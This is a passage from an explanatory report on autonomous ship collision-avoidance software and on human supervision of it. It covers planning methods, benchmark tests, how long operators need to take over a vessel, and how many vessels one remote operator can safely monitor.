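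In the fourth row, a 30-degree starboard turn gives the container ship a velocity of 7.5 knots east and 13 knots north. Then v is (−22.5, −13), r is still (3.75, 3.75), and the formulas for the closest point give a TCPA of 11.8 minutes and a DCPA of 1.37 miles. If the ship stays at 15 knots, any turn of less than about 22 degrees in either direction leaves its velocity inside the velocity obstacle.

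The two 30-degree turns are equally good by distance alone, but under Rule 15 the container ship should avoid passing ahead of the tanker, so the starboard turn is right. The basic method contains no traffic rules, so a designer has to add them or leave a person to apply them.

It also assumes that the other vessel will not turn and that the ship using it can change velocity instantly. More elaborate versions account for how the ship handles, but they require further approximations.

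### Predictive control

Another method, called model predictive control, is to simulate a limited number of manoeuvres, score each one and carry out the best. Johansen and colleagues' version combines 13 course changes, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, with four engine settings: normal speed, slow, stop and full reverse. That makes 52 candidates, including carrying on as before.

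For each candidate, the software simulates the ship's path, including the response of its steering and engine and the effects of wind and current. It compares this path with the other vessels' predicted paths at a series of future moments, and calculates a cost:

cost = largest value of (C × risk + κ × μ) + f + g

The software calculates the part in brackets for every vessel and every moment and keeps only the largest result. The terms are:

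- **Collision risk.** This is zero if the other vessel stays farther away than a chosen safe distance, d_safe. At any smaller distance d, risk = (1/t^p) × (d_safe/d)^q, where t is the time until that moment. Typical settings are p = 1 and q = 4.
- **Severity, C.** This grows with the square of the speed at which the two vessels are moving relative to each other, as the energy of an impact does.
- **Rule violation, μ.** This is 1 if the candidate breaks Rule 14 or 15 and 0 otherwise. The designer sets the size of the penalty, κ.
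- **Deviation, f.** This adds a cost for slowing down, for leaving the planned course and for changing the previous decision. Turns to port cost more than turns to starboard.
- **Grounding, g.** This adds a cost for paths that lead towards shallow water.

Suppose the safe distance is 1 mile and time is in minutes. A candidate that would bring another ship to half a mile in ten minutes has a risk of 2⁴/10, or 1.6, at that time. If the ship would be that close in five minutes, the risk is 3.2. If it would be 0.8 miles away in ten minutes, the risk is about 0.24. Because the distance ratio is raised to the fourth power, the software strongly favors candidates that stay far from other ships. Dividing by time gives priority to the most immediate danger, for which predictions are also more reliable.

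Breaking a rule carries a finite penalty, so the software can break one when every alternative scores worse. This is deliberate, because the software must still be able to choose the least bad option when a collision looks unavoidable. The formula also counts only the worst vessel and moment, so a path that passes uncomfortably close to three ships may get the same collision penalty as a path that passes close to one, which is less clearly desirable.

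Johansen and colleagues rerun the whole calculation about every five seconds, so the ship can react when another vessel does something unexpected. They also test a more cautious version that allows for errors of 1 metre per second in the other vessels' speed and 3 degrees in their direction. In one crowded crossing, the basic version steered between the other vessels, while the cautious version stopped and waited for them to pass.

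Each candidate keeps the same course change and engine setting for the whole simulated period, so the software cannot plan to turn now and slow down later. Allowing one change during that period would raise the number of candidates from 52 to 2,704.

The weights also need careful tuning, and Johansen and colleagues warn that adjusting one can upset the others. Lighthouse (2023), a Swedish maritime research centre, found that changing a few settings in a collision-avoidance algorithm changed the ship's actions. It concluded that other mariners may find autonomous ships hard to predict. A supervisor who has learned how one ship behaves cannot assume that another will behave the same way, even with the same software.

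### Executing and checking the manoeuvre

The autopilot turns the chosen course into rudder movements. In Johansen and colleagues' design, the software adds its course change to the course the autopilot is already following. Setting the change back to zero returns the ship to its route without a new plan.

Wind can make an otherwise safe manoeuvre unsafe. In one simulation, a ship was overtaking a slower vessel while two others approached from each side. Without an estimate of the wind, the software would have stopped the ship for a long time. With a crosswind of 5 metres per second included in the calculation, it turned the ship to starboard twice instead, because a stopped ship might drift into danger.

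The software checks its plan by repeating the earlier steps with new data. If it does this often, small errors may make the ship switch back and forth between two similar options. A penalty for changing a previous decision discourages this, but too large a penalty would make the ship slow to abandon a bad plan.

Eriksen and colleagues instead divide the work among three layers of software that plan over different lengths of time. One plans the whole route around fixed obstacles, and the other two deal with other vessels. The short-range layer compares a fixed set of manoeuvres, because the more efficient search in the layers above it can fail to find an answer. The design avoided collisions in all three simulated test scenarios.

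### Showing the operator which manoeuvres are safe

Most of these systems propose a single path. A supervisor who rejects it has to take over and analyse the encounter from the beginning. *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a screen designed to avoid this, an early attempt to share the choice of manoeuvre between software and operator.

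The screen shows the velocity obstacle as a graph, with changes of heading along one axis and changes of speed along the other. Red areas mark combinations that lead to a collision, blank areas mark safe ones, and an asterisk marks the software's proposal. The operator can let the proposal go ahead or choose another point in the blank area. If the operator picks a point in the red area, an alarm sounds.

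Automatic mode does not apply the COLREGs, because Huang and colleagues leave compliance to the operator. In their crossing test, the ship had to give way to a vessel on its starboard side, and the software proposed a turn to port, which avoided the collision but broke the rules. When the simulated operator chose a starboard turn instead, the software kept to it, because going back to port was no longer the smaller change.

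If the operator does nothing, the software carries out its own proposal, so an operator who is distracted for a moment may allow an illegal turn. Huang and colleagues accept that someone must watch the system all the time, and they compare it with driver-assistance systems that require the same.

Plans can also change faster than a person can comfortably review them. In a test where several ships all used the software, the software on one ship first planned to slow by 5 knots and turn to starboard. Sixteen seconds later, it planned instead to maintain speed and turn a further 13 degrees.

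The system can also show how much room remains for a manoeuvre. Its risk measure reaches 1 when the software can find no safe course or speed, and Huang and colleagues suggest that operators could postpone the manoeuvre until then. But by that point, as far as the software can tell, the ship can no longer avoid a collision without help from the other vessel. A useful warning would have to come earlier, by at least the time the operator needs to respond.

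All of these results come from computer simulations, and Huang and colleagues left the study of real operators to later work. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) did part of that work with four experienced officers in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*. They built on Johansen and colleagues' planner, which does take the COLREGs into account, and showed the officers why it ranked one manoeuvre above another. In their design, the supervisor approves the proposed manoeuvre or takes control, so the system no longer treats a lack of response as approval. The ship therefore needs a safe fallback in case the supervisor doesn't respond.

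### What benchmark tests show

Researchers have long tested this software on 22 standard encounters that Hayama Imazu proposed in 1987. DNV, a Norwegian ship-classification society, found two faults with them. Each encounter always starts with the ships in the same positions and at the same courses and speeds, although a small change can completely alter what the software does. When there are several ships, they are all on course to reach the same point at the same moment, which is unlikely in real traffic.

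DNV's replacement is a free set of 55 encounters, which Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues describe in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*. In each encounter, the ship under test meets one, two or three others. The set covers overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters, including combinations in which the ship must stand on for one vessel and give way to another. A companion program generates further variations and can add shallow water.

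MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, has built a simulation testbed for comparing such systems. *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) describes it as a proof of concept. The testbed scores safety, compliance with the COLREGs and operational performance, and MARIN has used it to compare two collision-avoidance systems. A follow-up project is meant to produce a framework that certification bodies could use.

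In October 2026, the British company Robosys reported that its VOYAGER AI software had been run through the 55 DNV encounters at MARIN. According to MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026), the tests also included dense traffic based on AIS records, fishing vessels, navigation near the shore and randomly generated encounters. The article gives no scores or pass mark. Its headline uses the word "Validates", but according to the text, the testbed will be able to validate systems "once mature".

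A system that passes all 55 encounters has shown that it can handle the basic situations under the rules. The test is useful because software that fails goes back for correction before anyone puts it on a ship. Pedersen and colleagues describe the set as a quick "pre-screening" and call for far more testing afterwards.

Passing is much weaker evidence of how often the software would fail at sea. The 55 encounters are not a random sample of real traffic, and even if they were, a perfect score would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 5% at the 95% confidence level. The encounters are also between power-driven vessels in sight of one another, so they do not test the separate rule for fog.

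The 20 test encounters that Pedersen and colleagues set out in full also start early, with the ships 10 to 20 minutes from their closest approach. A system could pass all 20 and still be unable to help when a small boat appears 45 seconds ahead of a fast ferry.

Lee and colleagues found that earlier test sets left out real collisions and changes of speed, and almost always left out weather and ports. So they built new scenarios from 19 collisions in South Korean waters between 2019 and 2023, 12 in open sea and seven in port. The cases include strong currents, high waves and poor visibility. But they excluded fishing and pleasure craft as target ships, so the new scenarios still omit many of the small boats that are hardest to detect.

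Another approach is to search for failures. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, a learning program steers the other ships, earning points for causing collisions with the ship under test and losing points for abrupt turns, so that the encounters stay plausible. The program needs no access to the collision-avoidance software's code, and it remained effective against a different version of that software. Every collision it finds gives the developers something specific to fix, but if it finds none, there may still be dangerous encounters it did not try.

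Simulations also need checking against real vessels. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* (Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel) describes a method from the German Aerospace Center that puts a real vessel among simulated traffic. The vessel responds with its actual steering and engines, without the risk of hitting another ship.

### Why fast computation does not make up for late detection

Software can choose a manoeuvre within a few milliseconds. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) averaged 0.65 milliseconds per calculation in a simulation with several vessels and shallow water. The slowest calculation took about 5.8 milliseconds.

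The ferry and the small boat in the earlier example are closing at 40 knots. They come about 12 centimetres closer during that slowest calculation, so a faster computer would save almost no time. Detecting the boat a tenth of a mile earlier would gain nine seconds.

How often the software plans can matter more than how fast it calculates. A system that reruns its plan every five seconds might not replan at all in the four seconds that the two racing yachts had. Tracking takes even longer. Averaging measurements over a longer period makes the track steadier by reducing the effect of random errors, but the software then takes longer to detect a turn.

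Meanwhile, the velocity obstacle grows. When the tanker is 15 minutes from collision, the container ship can keep a mile away by turning 22 degrees. If the software first detects the tanker six minutes before collision, the turn has to be 56 degrees, and at four minutes it has to be 90. These figures still assume an instant turn, so a real ship would need to turn further or start sooner. Slowing down also becomes impractical, because at six minutes the container ship would have to drop at once from 15 knots to less than 5.

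Late detection limits the supervisor in the same way. A screen like Huang and colleagues' can mark dangerous courses only for vessels on the software's list. If a kayak is missing from that list, a course straight towards it appears safe, and the supervisor can spot the kayak only in a camera image or by looking out of the window.

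## How long a person needs to take over

Regaining control of a vessel takes from less than 20 seconds, for some operators already watching a screen, to ten minutes, for a few captains who had to reach the bridge first. Much of that variation comes from where the person is when trouble starts and how researchers define taking over.

### The five stages of a takeover

A takeover has five stages:

- **Noticing.** The person sees the danger, or an alert draws attention to it.
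- **Understanding.** The person works out which vessels are involved, where they are heading and what the automation is doing about them.
- **Deciding.** The person judges whether to step in and chooses a manoeuvre.
- **Taking control.** The person reaches the controls and switches the vessel from automatic to manual.
- **Manoeuvring.** The person steers or changes speed, and the vessel responds.

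The time available already excludes the time the vessel needs to manoeuvre, so only the first four stages have to fit into it. In the earlier example of the fast ferry and the small boat, the crew had about 32 seconds. If noticing took 5 seconds, understanding 15, deciding 5 and taking control 3, they would have about 4 seconds to spare.

How quickly a person notices a problem depends on whether the automation detects it. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, distinguish two cases. If the software detects that it cannot handle an encounter, it can alert the supervisor. If it has failed without detecting the failure, the supervisor has to find the problem unaided. People who are concentrating on one thing can overlook something unexpected in plain view, an effect called inattentional blindness. *Gorillas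 on a boat* (2023) points out that this may be a serious problem for supervisors of autonomous vessels, because their job is to spot the unexpected.

The supervisor has to understand the automation as well as the traffic, since a correct manoeuvre can look like a fault. Jose and colleagues showed four officers explanations meant to help with this stage. The study collected the officers' opinions, so it does not show how many seconds an explanation saves. The software also had the exact position of every other vessel in the simulated encounters. An explanation based on a wrong position could mislead the supervisor.

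The supervisor may also decide to leave the automation alone, because overriding a correct manoeuvre (a false intervention) can create a new danger.

The stages do not always come in this order. In Cheng and colleagues' breakdown of the task, the operator presses the takeover button first, then assesses the risk of collision and chooses a strategy. An operator can therefore have control of a vessel before knowing what to do with it. A measurement that ends when the button is pressed may leave out much of the time spent understanding the situation and deciding what to do.

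### The ferry simulator experiment

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tested 32 people on a simulated ferry. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the whole experiment, and Cheng and colleagues analyse the errors people made.

Of the 32 participants, 16 were licensed navigators who worked on ferries along the Norwegian coast, and the other 16 regularly played video games. Eleven of the navigators held certificates for ships of any size. From a simulated control room, all the participants supervised a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre autonomous passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. To take over, they pressed a button on a control panel and then steered with a joystick.

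The ferry crossed back and forth on its own at 3 knots until a 7-metre boat came along the canal at about 5 knots. The ferry detected the boat 40 metres away and gradually stopped to let it pass. Stopping was a sensible response to the first boat, but it left the ferry in the path of a second. The automation could handle only one boat on a collision course, so the operator was responsible when there were two. If the operator did nothing, the second boat hit the ferry.

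The researchers varied five conditions:

| Condition | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the collision | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Task | One ferry, fewer than 10 boats nearby | Three ferries, 15 boats nearby |
| Warning | A takeover request on the screen | None |
| Watching beforehand | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Participant's background | Navigator | Gamer |

The second boat's starting point set the time limit. The boat travelled at 5 knots, so it started about 51 metres from the collision point for the 20-second limit and about 154 metres away for the 60-second limit. The clock started when the boat left its berth and stopped when the operator switched the ferry to manual control.

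Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as in time if it came before the collision. The table gives the share of takeovers that met this standard:

| Task and warning | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, warning | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, no warning | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, warning | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, no warning | 0% | 100% |

With a minute available, everyone took control before the collision, even with three ferries and no warning. With 20 seconds, everyone who had one ferry and a warning still took control in time, but nobody with three ferries and no warning did. The time limit had the clearest effect (p < 0.0001), followed by the warning (p = 0.007) and the difficulty of the task (p = 0.035). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect.

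An operator who presses the button one second before impact has still taken control before the collision, so Cheng and colleagues also asked whether the takeover was adequate. It counted as adequate only if both boats were more than about 15 metres from the ferry, the combined length of the ferry and one boat, when the operator took control. The second boat covered that distance in six seconds.

By this stricter measure, about 69% of takeovers were adequate with 60 seconds available and about 20% with 20 seconds. These figures are estimates from a Bayesian network, a model that combines the proportions observed under different conditions, rather than direct counts of trials. They give equal weight to both settings of every other condition. In the same model, 37.5% of takeovers with 20 seconds available came too late, and another 43% came when at least one boat was already within 15 metres.

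Some encounters remained dangerous after the operator took control. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the operator took over, and three more ended in one afterwards. Among operators who had 60 seconds and did take over, only a quarter of those who had watched for 5 minutes and a third of those who had watched for 30 minutes kept both boats more than 15 metres away for the rest of the encounter. Fifteen metres is a demanding standard in a narrow canal, where a boat could pass at 10 metres without colliding.

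For operators who had 20 seconds, the corresponding shares were zero after 5 minutes of watching and half after 30. This difference is more plausibly due to chance than to better steering, since the figures cover only the few sessions in which the operator took over before the collision. An extra 25 minutes of watching a screen is unlikely to have improved anyone's steering.

### What the ferry experiment can and cannot tell us

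Cheng and colleagues tested each combination of time, task and warning in a very small group of trials. They do not state the group sizes, but a result of 75% can come from as few as four trials. Three successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The perfect score at 60 seconds is more reliable because it combines four groups. But the 32 participants made only two interventions each, 64 in total. If half of those interventions had the 60-second limit, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9%.

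So the percentages in the table should not go into a safety calculation as they stand. The overall pattern is more credible, because performance was worse with less time, more ferries or no help, as expected. Veitch and colleagues also found worse performance under each of these conditions, though they call the help a decision support system.

Whether participants were gamers or navigators made no measurable difference to whether they took over in time (p = 0.99). Veitch and colleagues concluded that both groups had useful skills and neither did better overall, but an earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), reported that gamers had an advantage in some combinations of fleet size and decision support. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Steering a small ferry with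 a joystick uses little of what navigators learn about the COLREGs or handling large ships, so the result does not show that a gamer could supervise a container ship.

How long people had been watching had no clear effect on whether they took over in time (p = 0.16). Cheng and colleagues found that it did affect how close the boats were at takeover and whether operators had a plan. Veitch and colleagues describe the effects on performance as minor. Thirty minutes is short compared with a normal watch of several hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about how operators perform at the end of a long, quiet night watch.

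Some features of the test made takeover easier than it would be at sea. The researchers told participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the takeover request, which largely excluded operators who had looked away or left the desk. Each participant also had to intervene twice. The first time, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. The second time, participants had to detect the problem themselves, but by then they had good reason to expect one.

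The craft were also very slow. In 20 seconds, the second boat travelled about 51 metres. In the same time, the gap between the fast ferry and small boat in the earlier example, closing at 40 knots, would shrink by about 410 metres. A person might notice and understand the danger equally quickly in both cases, but the fast ferry would need much more room to turn.

The small ferry takes more than five seconds to travel its own length at 3 knots, and longer from a standstill. An operator who took over 19 seconds into the 20-second limit was in time by the researchers' definition, but probably too late to manoeuvre effectively. The 20-second and 60-second limits therefore overstate the time available, because they run until the collision.

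Cheng and colleagues conclude that operators most likely need more than 20 seconds to regain their understanding of a situation, but do not say how much more. They chose the two time limits after trying them on volunteers and tested nothing in between, so we cannot tell from the results whether 30 or 40 seconds would have been enough.

### Inland vessels and sudden handovers

An experiment on highly automated inland vessels points to a similar minimum. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 results from Shyshova and colleagues suggesting that takeovers would take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Rain, darkness, heavier traffic or an unfamiliar fault would probably make them longer.

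The NTNU participants who took over within 20 seconds had been told to watch and were timed only until they switched to manual, so their results do not contradict this finding. Based on the two experiments together, 20 seconds seems a poor design limit, even for someone already at the controls.

In a Japanese study, *Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency*, Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025) simulated a ship whose automation suddenly hands control to the officer on board. A whiteboard hid the display until the scenario began, so participants could not follow the traffic beforehand. They then had to avoid another vessel. The researchers compared students, officers and captains by whether they collided, how long they took to respond and what they did first.

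Among the participants who avoided a collision, the students and officers responded relatively quickly. They judged that they had too little time to understand the situation, so they first tried to gain time and distance. The captains took longer because they gathered enough information before acting.

A quick response can therefore mean that the person has understood very little. A system designed around the students' takeover times might hand over control too late for someone who wants to understand the traffic first. The captains' times might be longer than necessary if the person only needs to slow the ship at first.

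Acting first to gain time is often sensible, and Rule 8 of the COLREGs allows for it. But choosing that first action also requires some knowledge of the surroundings. In the NTNU scenario, the ferry ended up in front of one boat because it had stopped for another.

People also adjust their pace to the time they have. Drivers of automated cars generally take longer to resume control when the car gives them more notice, and they tend to do it better. A slow response to an early alert may therefore be a good sign. For the same reason, researchers cannot measure takeover time under one deadline and apply the result to another.

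### Captains called to the bridge

Ships already have a form of on-call supervision. An officer keeps watch, and the captain, called the master, may be asleep or working elsewhere until the officer asks for help. From the master's point of view, the ship runs by itself until the officer calls. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement as a model for a ship with automation on watch and a reduced crew on call.

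The researchers surveyed 47 masters online. Thirty-eight had answered emergency calls to the bridge, on average about 11 times in their careers. Threatened collisions were the most common reason for the calls, followed by technical failures.

The masters estimated how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The average was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call. Nine of the 47 masters said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and eight of these nine had last served on container ships, which are relatively fast. At 18 knots, such a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes.

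The correlation between masters' experience and the times they estimated was almost exactly zero. This may be partly because the estimates include the walk from the cabin, which experience does not shorten.

The survey also asked about particular calls. Not everyone answered these questions:

| | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to arrive and understand | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
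| Average time in which to avert the danger | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The masters took about as long in the most stressful cases as in recent ones, although they had less time. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters hurry to the bridge whatever the reason for the call and learn how urgent it is only when they arrive. Masters most often named collision avoidance as their most stressful situation, even though it is a familiar task for them. The researchers take this as a possible sign that officers had called too late.

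In the most stressful cases, masters had on average about five minutes left after they had understood the situation. This average does not mean that every master had enough time, because someone who needs ten minutes to take over may be called with only eight left.

All these figures come from memory, and people recalling an emergency years later may misjudge how long it lasted. Only 37 captains answered every question. A survey of working captains may also leave out some of those who responded too late. Wróbel and colleagues call their results preliminary and do not consider the sample representative.

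### What the person needs to be told

The survey also compared help from the officer with help from the bridge's alarms and messages. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, nine as partly effective and one as ineffective. Eighteen rated the alarms and messages as effective, eight as partly effective and 11 as ineffective.

An officer on watch can tell the master what has happened, what the other ship seems to be doing and what has already been tried, and can answer questions. Most bridge alarms signal a single condition, such as a ship that will pass too close, and the master has to put several of them together. On a ship with nobody on watch, the master would at first depend entirely on these alarms.

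The comparison is a reason for caution about existing equipment, which manufacturers did not design to hand over control of a whole ship, but a better automatic handover may still be possible. A designer could start by having the software provide the information a good officer would: which vessel matters, how much time is left, what manoeuvre is under way and why the person was called.

Christensen and colleagues tested a handover to a human operator in five runs with a real autonomous vessel in a harbour. They manually triggered an alert for a flag that marks divers in the water. A vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, then chose a cautious manoeuvre and displayed a short explanation. An operator ashore took control with a joystick and brought the vessel to a dock.

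The operators wanted a permanent, unmistakable sign of who was in control. They found it hard to divide their attention between a map and the camera view, and asked for the hazard's label, distance and bearing to appear on the camera image. They preferred a few words to a paragraph. Meeting several of these requests would shorten the understanding stage, though five runs of one scenario are not enough to show by how much.

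The model took about 30 seconds to choose and explain the manoeuvre. An operator with only 20 seconds would have had to act before the explanation arrived. In the researchers' tests on still images, faster models recognised hazards nearly as well and answered in about six or seven seconds. Even that would use up roughly a third of a 20-second limit, so a simple alarm should come before the explanation.

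The Japanese project MEGURI2040 is testing a much earlier alert. In exercises described in *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Kato, 2026), 16 deck officers acted as remote operators of a container ship. The automation raised an alert if another vessel was less than 12 minutes from its closest approach and would pass too close, for example within 0.7 nautical miles ahead. One operator monitored the ship, and a second decided when to act and carried out the manoeuvre.

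With 12 minutes' notice, an average master, who takes three minutes to respond, would have nine minutes left, and the slowest masters in the survey would have two. The ship's own manoeuvre would have to fit within that remaining time. The software can give 12 minutes' notice only if it is already tracking the other vessel by then, which in the earlier head-on example means at 6 miles. Kato's exercises assumed daylight, visibility of at least 10 miles and targets detected by AIS and radar. A wooden fishing boat without AIS might not meet the last condition.

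The officers also practised steering with a communication delay, shown as 30 seconds in a diagram of the exercise. That is about 4% of a 12-minute warning, but it is longer than the time available in the shorter NTNU trials. Under those conditions, a remote operator with that delay could not have prevented a collision, however quickly they reacted.

Kato did not measure takeover times but asked the officers which skills a remote operator needs. Kato concluded that experience at sea is essential, and that the operator who makes the decisions may need more than five years of it. This seems to conflict with the NTNU result, but the tasks were different. Kato's operators had to judge when to begin an early manoeuvre in coastal traffic, while the NTNU participants had to get a small ferry out of the way. Kato's conclusion also rests on the opinions of people who all had sea experience, so it is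 weaker evidence than a test that compared them with newcomers.

Other experiments from 2026 cover different parts of the operator's work. Murai (2026), in *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, recorded a captain's eye movements and heart signals during a replay of four ships' voyages, in which nobody could take control. Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, simulated a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost data link on an uncrewed river ferry. The remote operator had to coordinate with passengers and rescuers. An operator already dealing with a fire would presumably be slower to notice an approaching boat than the NTNU participants were.

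### Why the takeover times cannot be averaged

The studies started and stopped the clock at different points:

| Study | Where the person was | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | At the controls, watching | The second boat leaves its berth | Operator switches to manual |
| Konishi and colleagues | At the controls, display hidden | The display becomes visible | First response to the emergency |
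| Wróbel and colleagues | Anywhere on the ship | The officer calls | Master is on the bridge and ready to decide |

The time measured in the NTNU trials without a warning includes noticing the danger. The figure from the masters' survey leaves this out, because the officer had already noticed the danger, but it includes the walk to the bridge. Because the two figures cover different stages, their average would not describe any real situation. Neither includes the time the vessel needs to respond.

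A designer has to estimate a vessel's takeover time by adding up the stages that apply to it. An on-call operator in a room next to the control desk needs time to hear the alert, sit down, understand the traffic and take control. The masters' three-minute figure may be too long for that person, and the NTNU limits leave out the interruption. A safe limit also has to allow for the slowest likely response (T_MR), which in the masters' survey was more than three times the average.

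For large ships in open water, someone at the controls usually needs only a small part of the time available. The two ships in the earlier head-on example had ten minutes, and a response of 20 or 30 seconds would use at most 5% of that. A master called from a cabin would use about three minutes on average, but the slowest would use all ten. If radar tracking had already taken three minutes, a master who needed five would have two minutes left to choose and begin a manoeuvre.

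For the fast ferry, a takeover of just over 20 seconds would leave less than 12 of the 32 seconds for delays such as a late alert or hesitation. Someone already on the bridge and looking ahead might take over in time, but a master in a cabin could not. The racing yachts had four seconds, too short for any handover in these studies.

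## Watching several vessels at once

Remote supervision saves the most money if one person can look after several vessels. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026), a field study from the technology company ABB, describes one remote-centre operator whose business model depends largely on cutting onboard crew costs. On short routes, these make up an estimated 50% to 60% of operating costs. But someone who is busy with one vessel must finish or drop that task before starting to take over another, and this wait adds to the takeover time.

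### Switching between vessels

Operators who switch to another vessel have to understand a new situation from scratch. The traffic, the duties under the COLREGs and the vessel's handling may all differ. Man and Persson visited Nordic ferries and shore centres, and their study included 44 maritime professionals, 27 with a background in navigation and 17 engineers or technical experts. The participants described frequent switching as mentally demanding.

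Experienced mariners were also worried about a "carryover effect", in which an operator transfers an assumption from one vessel to another. For example, an operator who has just made one ferry give way might make the next one give way too, when it should hold its course. These are professional opinions, so they do not show how common the problem is. In the NTNU simulator, the people supervising three ferries also had more traffic to follow, so switching may explain only part of their worse results.

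Operators ashore also cannot feel the ship move, hear it or smell it. Engineers told Man and Persson that they noticed odd noises and smells before a fault was serious enough to set off an alarm. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) expects remote operators to depend more on their equipment because they lack such cues. A microphone could restore some of these cues for one ship, but an operator would struggle to tell apart the sounds of six engine rooms.

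Touch signals may replace part of what is missing. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared visual signals, touch signals and the two combined for people monitoring ground and air vehicles. Participants reported better awareness with touch signals, alone or combined, than with visual signals alone, and no increase in workload. They rated their own awareness, so the result does not show that they would have responded sooner. With several vessels, the signal would also have to show which one needed help.

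### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many robots one person can serve, called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and how much effort each intervention takes. If that effort is measured as time, the formula is:

fan-out = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

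Suppose a vessel can run alone for 57 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. Fan-out is 57/3 + 1, or 20. The operator spends 3 minutes on each of the 20 vessels in turn and returns to the first after an hour, just as it needs attention again.

This works only if the vessels need help one at a time and on schedule. The operator is busy for the whole hour, so any call that comes early has to wait. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a simple robot stops at an obstacle and waits for instructions, so it loses only time. But a ship that needs help to avoid a collision keeps getting closer to the other vessel while it waits.

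Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting to the formula after studying operators of simulated military drones. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Their version is:

fan-out = time alone ÷ (intervention time + waiting time) + 1

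With an average wait of three minutes, the estimate for the vessels above falls from 20 to 10.5. In the drone simulation, including waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the main cause. Capacity was still 36% lower in a highly automated version in which operators only handled exceptions. These percentages apply to one drone mission and may be quite different for ships. Cummings and Mitchell say the revised formula gives an upper limit, so a company should not use it to set staffing levels.

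How long a vessel is left alone depends partly on the operator's judgement. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. In their experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. If the operator in the earlier example felt the need to check each vessel after ten minutes, fan-out would fall from 20 to about four. An operator who trusted the vessels for too long could have a higher calculated fan-out, but would find some problems late.

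### How often two vessels need help at once

A small queue calculation shows why the average workload is a poor guide. Suppose each vessel needs three minutes of attention once an hour on average, at random and independently of the others. While the operator is helping one vessel, any of the others may call. For n vessels, the chance of at least one more call in those three minutes is:

chance = 1 − e^(−(n − 1) × 3/60)

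With three vessels, two others could call, so the exponent is −0.1 and the chance is about 10%. With six, the exponent is −0.25 and the chance is about 22%. The last column assumes that fog raises the rate to four calls an hour from each vessel.

| Vessels | Attention needed per hour | Chance of another call during a call | The same chance in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 minutes | 10% | 33% |
| 6 | 18 minutes | 22% | 63% |
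| 14 | 42 minutes | 48% | 93% |
| 20 | 60 minutes | 61% | 98% |

The operator of six vessels receives 144 calls a day, and another vessel calls during about 32 of them, even though the operator is free for 42 minutes of every hour. With three vessels, there would be about seven such overlaps a day, so doubling the fleet makes them more than four times as frequent.

Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, supervising 14 vessels would stay within that limit, yet nearly half of all calls would overlap with another. Limiting workload alone therefore does little to keep waits short.

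The danger of an overlap depends on the time available. A call that arrives at a random moment during a three-minute intervention waits a minute and a half on average and three minutes at most. Two cargo ships that recognise each other ten minutes before the last effective manoeuvre usually have time for that delay. The fast ferry had only 32 seconds. If a takeover needs 20 seconds, the call can wait no more than 12, and about 93% of overlapping calls would wait longer. Even one other vessel on the operator's list is therefore a serious risk for such a ferry.

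The calculation also assumes that problems are independent, but they often aren't. Vessels in the same area sail into the same fog and meet the same fishing fleet. In the fog example, six vessels need 72 minutes of attention per hour, so the queue grows until the weather clears. Vessels with the same software may also misread the same kind of situation, and a failed data link can cut off every supervised vessel at once. Man and Persson saw a connection fail during one of their visits to a remote centre.

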